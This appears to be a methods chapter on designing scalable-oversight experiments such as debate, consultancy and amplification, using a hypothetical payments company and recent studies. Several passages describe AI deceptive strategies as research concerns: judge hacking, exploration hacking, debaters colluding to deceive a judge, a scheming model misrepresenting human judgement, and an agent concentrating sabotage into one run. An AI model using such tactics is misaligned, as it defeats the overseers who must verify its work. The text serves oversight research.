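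Elasky and colleagues later reviewed all 1,140 tasks again and flagged 646 of them. In the new version they changed 768 tasks, left 368 alone and dropped 4. AI models did most of the reviewing, and the team compared their judgements with a stronger model's on only five transcripts, so 646 is a rough count. It is also unclear how much label errors explain the 90% false positive rate in the February experiment, because the February post says its runs used the repaired tasks, but the later paper says they used the original ones.

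Engineers should check the labels in the answer key before any judge sees the programs. If the company corrects the key only where it disagrees with the judge, the judge's score can only rise, because nobody looks for cases where both are wrong.

### Fixing groups and rules before the results

An experimenter may expect debate to help most on hard programs. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally hard, the judge assesses about 70% of them correctly under each protocol, and its mistakes are random. If the experimenter labels the 300 programs that the judge got wrong after consultancy "hard", consultancy scores 0% on them and debate scores about 70%. Debate's apparent 70-point advantage on hard programs comes entirely from how the experimenter chose the group.

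Elasky and Nakasako's most encouraging result may have a mild form of this problem. On the hardest questions, answers were 18.4 points more accurate in debates with one proposer than in consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako describe these as questions on which both models' participants mostly fail. If they selected the questions using failures in the same runs, chance could have produced part of the lead. An experimenter can avoid this doubt by sorting questions with a separate model or a separate set of attempts.

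Difficulty groups are one of many choices that can distort a result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. She ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

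Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. For AI experiments, her template requires the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the rule for excluding responses, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts they tried during development, since they may have kept the one that gave the expected answer.

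Researchers can change a plan for good reasons if they report the change. Liu and colleagues list how their study of rhetorical tricks departed from its plan. They halved the bonus for a correct verdict to save money, excluded people who read implausibly fast, and dropped the hypothesis that human and AI judges would differ. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) goes further and gives a dated list of every preregistered experiment in its programme, with the verdict on each. Readers can count the failures and see which null results had enough data to be informative.

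Preregistration does not correct a bad measure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the predicted effect appeared under the preregistered scoring method but disappeared when the researchers scored the same episodes against ground truth.

### A study built to survive an inconclusive result

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, October 2026) shows how much researchers can learn from a study whose main test is inconclusive. Wang studied training against a judge, without debate, to find out whether the speed and extent of judge hacking depend on the judge's own ability or on the gap in ability between the judge and the model being trained.

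With only one judge per model, these two explanations would be hard to separate, because a weaker judge would also mean a smaller gap. Wang therefore crossed models with judges, training two small Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics with eight judges, in twelve combinations and 42 training runs.

Wang also named in advance two pairs of combinations for which the gap explanation made a clear prediction. In one pair, the smaller model faced a judge about six times its size and the larger model faced a judge about five times its size. If the gap determined how soon a judge was fooled, the smaller model should have taken at least as long to fool its judge as the larger model did. It instead fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner, at a threshold Wang had also fixed in advance. The result for the other pair was in the same direction.

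The work had seven stages. Before each one, Wang wrote a specification and recorded its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the file still produces the same hash, it hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. To prove the date as well, a researcher has to deposit the hash with someone else.

Training against the judge did not raise accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points in any combination. This alone could mean that the judge's reward was useless or that the training recipe could not teach these models anything. To find out which, Wang repeated the recipe with rewards based on the true answers. The larger model gained 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge's reward was the problem for that model. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its flat accuracy could not be attributed to the judge. The specification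 had fixed the wording of the conclusion for each possible outcome. Wang's prediction for the larger model was wrong.

Wang screened eight measurements that might predict, before training, how badly a model would fool a given judge, then locked in the best one and tested it blind on three new judges. It ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly. A simpler measure, the AUC (the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one), ranked all three pairs correctly. But a random ranking of three judges is completely correct one time in six, so the test could not show which predictor was better.

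The study still found that judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The named pairs count against the gap explanation for speed, but, as Wang reports, twelve combinations were too few to separate the two explanations formally.

The evidence covers one task, very small models and two to four runs per combination. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it came from a different family, so the study barely tests the case that scalable oversight is about. Wang chose some measures after seeing results, including the main measure of how deeply a judge was fooled. In one equivalence test, the result cleared its margin of 0.15 by 0.007, and Wang had already seen half the data when he set that margin. His appendix lists each of these choices, so readers can discount the results accordingly.

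### A complete design for debates about code

The payments company can now plan a full experiment on proposer–critic debate. The experiment mainly tests whether debate makes a weak model judge at least 5 points more accurate than open consultancy does. All numbers in this design are illustrative.

The company takes 1,200 specifications from its private backlog, so that no model has seen solutions to them. The proposer writes programs for each specification, and engineers test and read the programs to label them sound or faulty. The company keeps one program per specification, 600 sound and 600 faulty. Because the two groups are the same size, accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

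**Difficulty groups.** A model not otherwise used in the experiment attempts each specification ten times. Specifications it solves 0–3 times are hard, 4–7 medium and 8–10 easy. Each group has 400 programs, half of them faulty. Within a single group, the experiment can reliably detect a gain of about 8 points, so the company treats smaller differences between groups as tentative evidence.

**Judges.** The judges are two models, one clearly weaker than the debaters and one close to them in ability, and sixty human reviewers. People are included because Carro and colleagues found that people and models can respond differently to the same debates. Each reviewer judges ten programs after a debate, ten after a consultancy and five with a decisive critique, and never sees a program twice. This covers 600 programs under each of the two protocols, enough to detect a gain of about 7 points among people.

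**Conditions.** The model judges see every condition in this table, in random order and with no memory of earlier verdicts.

| Condition | What the judge sees besides the specification and program | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | Nothing | 1,200 |
| Open consultancy | The proposer's defence | 1,200 |
| Critique only | The critic's opening speech | 1,200 |
| Full debate | The defence, the critique and a reply from each side | 1,200 |
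| Decisive critique | A correct critique written by an engineer | 300 |
| Misleading critique | A critique of similar length that argues for the wrong verdict | 300 |

**Sample size.** The company assumes that the judge will be right under one protocol and wrong under the other on 30% of programs, which is more cautious than the 21% in Elasky and Nakasako's data. With 1,200 programs, the difference in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy has a standard error of 1.6 points. The company reports a gain if the 95% interval lies above zero, which requires an observed lead of about 3.1 points. It rules out a 5-point gain if the observed lead is below about 2.4 points. If the true gain is 5 points, the experiment has an 89% chance of detecting a gain. If there is no true gain, it has a 94% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain. A true gain of 2 or 3 points could lead to either conclusion.

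**Analysis.** Several conditions share the same programs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how a single statistical model can handle more than two conditions while keeping the benefit of pairing. Because each reviewer gives many verdicts, the company would add a term for each reviewer to the model.

**Checks.** The plan sets a pass mark for each check. The marks are matters of judgement, and another team might reasonably choose others.

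- Labels: two engineers who have seen no verdicts recheck 200 random programs and find at most 4 wrong labels.
- Room: the judge is right about no more than 85% of programs with no help.
- Use: decisive critiques raise the judge's accuracy, with a 95% interval above zero. With 300 programs, a true gain of 10 points would pass about nine times in ten.
- Independence: misleading critiques lower accuracy by less than half as much as decisive ones raise it.
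- Knowledge: the critic's own verdicts are at least 5 points more accurate than the unaided judge's.
- Content: the critic identifies the actual fault in at least 70% of the faulty programs it rejects.

### Readings fixed in advance

The company writes this table before running anything. It uses the first matching row as the main reading. It also reports every other matching row, because two checks can fail together, as they did in Elasky and colleagues' null pairings.

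| Pattern | Reading fixed in advance | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers find more than 4 wrong labels in 200 | No comparison can be trusted | Correct the whole key without looking at verdicts, then rescore every condition |
| The data neither show a gain nor rule out 5 points | Undecided | Add programs and change nothing else |
| No gain, and the unaided judge exceeds 85% | Too little room to improve | Use harder programs or a weaker judge |
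| No gain, and decisive critiques do not help | The judge cannot use arguments, so debate remains untested | Train or replace the judge, then repeat only the decisive critiques |
| No gain, and the critic is no better than the judge | The critic has too little to add | Keep the judge and programs, and use a stronger critic |
| No gain, and a better critic seldom identifies the fault | The critic's knowledge does not reach the judge | Require the critic to name a line and an input that fails |
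| Critique alone helps, but full debate does not | The rest of the exchange cancels the critic's help | Remove the defence and the replies one at a time |
| No gain, and misleading critiques pull the judge nearly as far as decisive ones | The judge is copying the critic | Hide the critic's verdict and have the judge run the critic's test case |
| Same accuracy, with fewer faulty programs accepted and more sound ones rejected | The judge has become stricter without becoming more discerning | Penalise the critic for false alarms |
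| Every check passes, and the data rule out a 5-point gain | Evidence against this form of debate for these models and this kind of code | Repeat once with new programs, then train the debaters |

Suppose the weak judge scores 69% with the program only, 70% after a consultancy and 70.8% after a full debate. Debate's lead of 0.8 points over consultancy rules out a 5-point gain. The labels are good, and the critic is right 79% of the time and usually identifies the fault. Decisive critiques add 14 points and misleading ones subtract 5. With the critique alone, the judge scores 76.1%. These results match the seventh row, so the company should keep the critic and find out which of the other speeches cancels its benefit. If the company had compared only debate with consultancy, it might have abandoned a critic whose critiques alone raise the judge's score 6 points above consultancy.

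Some results will not fit any row. When Wang added the smaller judge, the outcome matched neither of the directions he had specified, and he reported that. The company should do the same and label any explanation it thinks of afterwards as a guess to test next.

### A shorter design for amplification

In the main comparison, the company tests one round of amplification, without training, against the same model reasoning step by step in one reply. The comparison uses 1,000 questions about the company's programs and needs no experts except those who write the answer key.

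Experts then work on a random sample of 230 of these questions, replacing the model at one stage at a time. If 30% of results differ, as before, this sample gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a stage whose replacement recovers 10 points. Limiting each tree to two levels of three parts keeps the work manageable, because experts answer nine subquestions per tree instead of the 27 that a third level would require. The nine subanswers from one tree are correlated, so the sample size is still 230, not 2,070.

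The company fixes four readings beforehand:

- If true subanswers recover at least 10 points, the model's answers are a weak stage, and the next test uses a stronger model for the parts alone.
- If an expert's combination does, the next test trains the model to combine correct subanswers.
- If an expert's split does, two more people write splits of the same questions, and the company says that a task resists decomposition only if all of these splits fail.
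- If accuracy stays below 90% with experts at every stage, someone first checks the answer key.

### Two objections

The model verdicts in such designs are cheap. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of whether clearer instructions make AI judges agree with people, collected 129,770 verdicts for $236.69. The payments design needs 10,800 verdicts from its two model judges. Even if each verdict cost a hundred times as much because debates are long, the total would be about $2,000, plus the cost of generating the debates. Wang's whole study used about 67 hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

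People's time costs more. If each verdict takes 20 minutes, the 60 reviewers need 500 hours in total. Writing 300 decisive critiques at half an hour each takes 150 hours, and rechecking the labels might take another 100. The checks therefore increase the human effort by about half, and a small team may not be able to do them all.

Working in stages saves money. The company can first try 50 decisive critiques on the model judges and measure the critic's accuracy, then hire reviewers only if both results look promising. Similarly, Wang required a judge to reach an AUC of 0.60 before he trained any model against it, and two candidate judges failed. A team that still cannot afford the full design can run a small exploratory study, provided it does not present a null result as evidence against debate.

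The other objection is that taking many side measurements makes it easier to read the results selectively. With ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, and an experimenter who likes debate can usually find a check to blame for a null result. The ease of running AI experiments makes this worse, as Vaccaro argues, because a researcher can try another prompt in seconds and leave no record of it.

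The design limits this freedom in two ways. First, only one comparison decides whether debate helped, and the other measurements only determine which of the company's pre-written rows applies. Second, the design corrects for the number of tests. In Holm's method, the smallest of *k* *p*-values must fall below 0.05/*k*, the next below 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on until one fails. Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons. If debate had no effect, we would expect one or two of these to look significant by chance. They did not correct across the whole set, but the gains in their three successful pairings remain significant when Holm's method is applied to the five main comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison so that users cannot correct only the ones they chose to report.

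A rule fixed in advance can still give a misleading answer. One of Wang's rules led to the conclusion that the size of the trained model mattered only under the strong judge. He did not adopt that conclusion, because the effect disappeared at another threshold he had also registered. He made that decision after seeing the data, but he published the original rule with its result, so readers who disagree can go back to it.

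## What a failure with current models says about stronger ones

Suppose the payments company runs its full experiment, every check passes, and the data rule out a 5-point gain. The company then has good evidence against this form of debate with this year's models. The result may not hold for the stronger models the company will have next year.

The failure could disappear as debaters and judges improve. Elasky and colleagues found gains only where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so a better critic might turn a null result into a gain. But if debaters improve faster than the people or models judging them, a success could also disappear. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer hacked a weaker judge sooner, although an extra round of debate offset this.

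A single pairing of debaters and judge supports neither prediction, because it doesn't show how the result changes with ability. A second pairing with stronger debaters and a stronger judge helps only a little, since either change could explain a difference in the results, so the experimenter needs to vary the two separately. The table shows invented results for four models, numbered from weakest to strongest. Each figure is debate's lead over consultancy in percentage points.

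| Debaters | Judge: Model 1 | Judge: Model 2 | Judge: Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | −4 | +5 | +2 |
| Model 4 | −7 | +1 | +9 |

If a company always uses last year's model to judge this year's, its results follow the grid's diagonal, and the null result in the top left corner becomes a 9-point gain. If the judge never improves, the results follow a column down, and the same null result becomes a 7-point loss. Human reviewers are closer to the judge that never improves. The grid takes less work than nine separate experiments because all three judges can read the same transcripts.

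Carro and colleagues filled in one row of such a grid by keeping the debater the same and changing the judge, so their results cannot show what happens when the debater improves. They did not report the debater's accuracy on the task, because arguing persuasively for a claim it knows is false is a different skill from answering correctly. A full grid therefore needs a measure of each model's debating skill.

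### Rating judges and debaters on the same scale

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models as both judges and debaters and fitted a curve to the results. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The ratings ranged from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o.

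They then gave each model two more Elo ratings, one for judging debates and one for debating, which they fitted to how often each judge reached the right verdict with each debater.

The next step was to relate these debate ratings to general ability. Engels and colleagues assumed a curve with three parts. Below some level of ability, *g*₁, a model cannot do the task at all and its rating is flat. Between *g*₁ and a higher level, *g*₂, the rating rises in a straight line. Above *g*₂ the model has mastered the task and the rating is flat again. In the middle part:

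debate rating = *R*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁)

Here *g* is general ability, *R*₁ is the rating on the lower plateau, and α is the slope. If α is 0.5, a judge who gains 200 points of general ability gains 100 points as a judge. It would then win 64% of the time against debaters it used to beat half the time. A failure could also disappear at higher ability, because a judge on the lower plateau cannot follow the debates. A null result with that judge is therefore no evidence about judges above *g*₁.

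Real data may not include both plateaus, and a curve with more parameters always fits at least as well. Engels and colleagues therefore compared a straight line, a line with either plateau and a line with both, using the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

*L* is the probability of the data under the fitted curve, *k* is the number of parameters, and a lower AIC is better. Adding a plateau lowers the AIC only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1.

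The debates used questions from four datasets. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, more capable models had higher ratings as judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues call the main pattern promising because a good judge might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

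If the debaters' curve really is flat, stronger debaters would not change the judge's accuracy. Accuracy would depend only on the judge's ability, and the capability gap would have no effect of its own. In contrast, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more skilled debaters made the judge more accurate.

### Beyond the range of the data

Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the supervised model is 400 points stronger than the initial supervisor. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The estimated success rate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

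Engels and colleagues calculated the 51.7% rather than measuring it. The calculation allows for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every link must hold, so the probabilities multiply. For example, a chain of two links that each hold 72% of the time succeeds 52% of the time. The calculation uses the number of links that gives the best chance of success.

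The estimate depends on a gap wider than the 274 points between the strongest and weakest models tested. It assumes that the fitted lines continue without reaching a plateau, and the AIC cannot detect a plateau that begins above the strongest model in the data.

The evidence within the tested range is also limited because each dataset supplied only 20 questions. If a judge and debater met once on each question, a 50% win rate would have a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 72%. The fit combines many pairings, which reduces this noise, but they all used the same 20 questions. Other questions might give a different slope, as BoolQ did.

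The format was also fixed, with debaters defending assigned answers for three rounds before a judge who could not see the source text. Engels and colleagues measured how often the judge was right, rather than how much debate improved on the judge's own answer. The curve may therefore rise partly because better models can answer more of the questions without debate. Running the same grid with an unaided judge would separate this effect from the benefit of debate.

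In each pairing, the same model also evidently argued both sides, so any improvement in lying came with an equal improvement in rebuttal. This may be why the debaters' curve was flat. A strong liar facing a weaker honest model could produce a different curve.

Engels and colleagues say they assume the debaters really oppose each other, although advanced models might work together to deceive the judge. Such cooperation could appear suddenly once models can recognise the opportunity, so a curve fitted to models that never cooperate would not predict it.

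An experimenter can test part of the extrapolation with data she already has. She could leave out every pairing with a gap above 200 points, fit the curve to the rest, and predict the results she left out. If the predictions fail at 250 points, she has little reason to trust the curve at 400.

### When the better protocol depends on the judge

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) gives an example of a result that may reverse as the judge improves. The paper compares debate with a cooperative procedure. Two strong models that disagree on a question read each other's reasoning, list the points of conflict and say which of them has the better argument on each. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the verdict. In the debates, neither model could change its answer.

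The experiment used 620 cases from three datasets of expert-level questions, and in each case exactly one of the two models was right at the start. Averaged over two pairs of models, two judges and the three datasets, the judge was right 62.1% of the time after cooperation and 49.2% after debate. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have scored 50%. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than either procedure.

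The researchers then added a stronger judge, GPT-4, for one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On each dataset, they ranked the three judges by how well they did unaided. Cooperation was 6.3 points more accurate than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate with the two stronger groups.

This could happen because accuracy depends less on the judge after cooperation than after debate. The cooperating models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy after cooperation therefore depends mostly on the two models and should stay about flat as judges improve. After a debate, the judge always has to choose between rival answers, so accuracy should rise with the judge's ability. If the range of judges is wide enough, the two accuracy curves will cross.

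Suppose the payments company's reviewers are right 62% of the time after cooperation, whatever their ability, but after a debate the weakest are right 50% of the time, the middle group 62% and the best 74%. A team that tests only the middle group will find no difference between the two protocols. With 10,000 programs, the team could show that the protocols are almost exactly equal for that group, yet it would be wrong by 12 percentage points if it assumed the same for either of the other groups. A larger sample makes the result more precise for the judges tested, but only a test with other judges can show whether it applies to them.

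The evidence for a reversal is weak. Each of the three groups covers 367 questions. If the judge was right under only one of the two protocols on 30% of them, as assumed in the payments design, each difference has a 95% interval of about ±5.6 points. Cooperation's lead with the weakest judges is then just outside the range of chance, but the true differences with stronger judges could easily be zero. The ranking is also fragile, since on one dataset GPT-4o-mini ranked below a small Gemma model because it got two fewer questions right out of 126.

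The researchers assume that the cooperating models are honest, but the models still often agreed on the wrong answer. On the hardest dataset, either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 started with the right answer in every case. The two nearly always reached agreement, but the judge was right only about 38% of the time. A judge who accepts nearly every agreement offers little protection against models that deliberately agree on a falsehood.

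### A safety case built on debate

An experimenter can ask which part of the argument for debate a failure weakens, instead of extrapolating an accuracy score. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out that argument step by step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset.

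The developer trains the agent through debate and has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible. In technical terms, it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because the developer keeps training the agent on debates about its current work.
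4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The claim about training requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the agent has not left a much better strategy untried. A model might deliberately avoid a strategy so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a critic might never use a certain kind of counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees against this. One test they suggest is to freeze one player and train its opponent further. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, it probably had not been deliberately avoiding better strategies.

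To argue that good play means few errors, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process that is impractical to run. It would explore the whole tree of arguments and counterarguments, then ask a simulated human judge about each one. A real debate follows only one path through this tree. Their claim requires that this path give nearly the same answer as the whole tree, and that the whole tree usually give the right answer. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first requirement, because the whole tree would expose a flaw that neither debater can find.

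The other requirement depends on stability and good human input. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic human errors. The simulated judge must also copy human judgement faithfully, and a scheming model in that role might misrepresent it on purpose.

In a recent study of rhetorical tricks by Liu and colleagues, noticing a trick did not seem to protect human judges from it. Of the 13 judges whose explanations alluded to a bias, 8 sided with the debater who used it, about the same share as among judges who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in reasoning (104 of 162). Only 2 of the 8 judges who looked for inconsistencies sided with that debater, but eight people are too few to support a rule for training judges.

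Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can make the whole argument strong. They leave the evidence for some claims blank, including the claim about stability.

### Which premise a failure weakens

The table connects the main kinds of negative result to this argument. The last column considers how each might change with stronger models.

| Negative result | Premise it weakens | With stronger models |
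|---|---|---|
| People choose the wrong side despite seeing decisive evidence | Human input is good enough | Probably no better, since the people stay the same |
| The honest side cannot find the flaw in a false argument | Debate matches the full tree | Unclear, since both hiding and finding flaws may improve |
| Small changes to subanswers reverse the result | The task is stable | Depends on whether models find better ways to split it |
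| Players stop improving although a better strategy exists | Training reached the equilibrium | Possibly worse, if models avoid the strategy deliberately |
| A player wins more often as the judge's errors increase | Good play means few errors | Probably worse without changes to the rules or the judge |
| Untrained debaters bring no gain | None directly | Training might produce a gain |

Training failures that look alike can weaken different claims. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, training made the critic better at the game, but it learned to win by writing at length, so the game was rewarding the wrong thing. In Guan and Hou's experiment, the prover hardly learned to play. That result is evidence about whether training can find good strategies, but it doesn't show whether good strategies would be honest.

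Judge accuracy bears on only a small part of the safety case. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates as evidence that systematic human error is limited, and list three problems with that evidence. Nobody knows how little error is enough. Results from mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, may not carry over to questions without an answer key. Judges may also have unidentified biases on those questions. Elasky and colleagues likewise say they tested a narrower prerequisite: whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal on tasks with checkable answers.

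Even perfect judge accuracy in an experiment would leave several premises untested. A model could argue honestly in every trial debate while holding back its most effective lies. The experiment also wouldn't show whether continued training will keep up with changes in the agent's work, or whether the data centre is secure.

Accuracy also doesn't show that rare errors are harmless. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each of 100 runs, and 0.1% of all its actions are bad. Spread evenly, that is one bad action per run, but an agent that can coordinate across runs could put all 100 bad actions in a single run. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error, so they need to show that the agent cannot coordinate across runs.

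Conversely, a null result about judge accuracy is not evidence for or against these premises, so it is no reason to stop research on exploration hacking or secure deployment. Those problems also arise with other training methods.

### What UK AISI wants measured

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Buhl and colleagues work, published a research agenda in 2025 that draws on the same safety case. Only two of the seven empirical problems it lists are close to the usual debate experiment. One is to test whether debate works with people or current models, especially in its prover–estimator form. The other is to compare ways of organising human judgements.

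Two more problems concern the theory's assumptions. UK AISI wants a dataset that shows whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice, and tests of how much small changes affect a protocol's results. For another two, researchers would train models to do exploration hacking deliberately, then look for ways to prevent or measure it. The last problem is to stop a model from choosing whichever acceptable answers serve a hidden aim.

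UK AISI also describes three ways to get evidence about future models. Sandwiching is the most familiar, but it requires tasks on which some person can check the result. Such tasks may be unusually easy to supervise, so a protocol that works on them could still fail on harder ones. This limits the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. If debate fails even where checking is easy, and the judge and debaters were competent, it is unlikely to work on harder tasks.

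Another approach is to argue in theory that a method will scale, then test the argument's assumptions, which may not require superhuman tasks. The payments company could write false arguments with 8, 32 and 128 steps, each containing one known flaw, and measure how often critics of increasing ability find it. If every critic fails at 128 steps and the stronger critics do little better than the weaker ones overall, the company has stronger evidence about future models than a null result at one length could give. If each stronger critic can handle much longer arguments, the failure may be temporary, provided that dishonest debaters do not learn to write longer arguments just as quickly.

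The remaining approach starts with a misaligned model. One team trains a hidden bad habit into it, and another applies the alignment method without knowing what the habit is. They then measure how much of the habit remains. For the payments company, the habit could be leaving a fault in any program that uses a particular supplier's library. If debate training removed the habit from a small model but not from a larger one with the same judge, the company would have direct evidence that the training stops working as the gap between model and judge widens. It could then repeat the test with a stronger judge to see whether the training works again.
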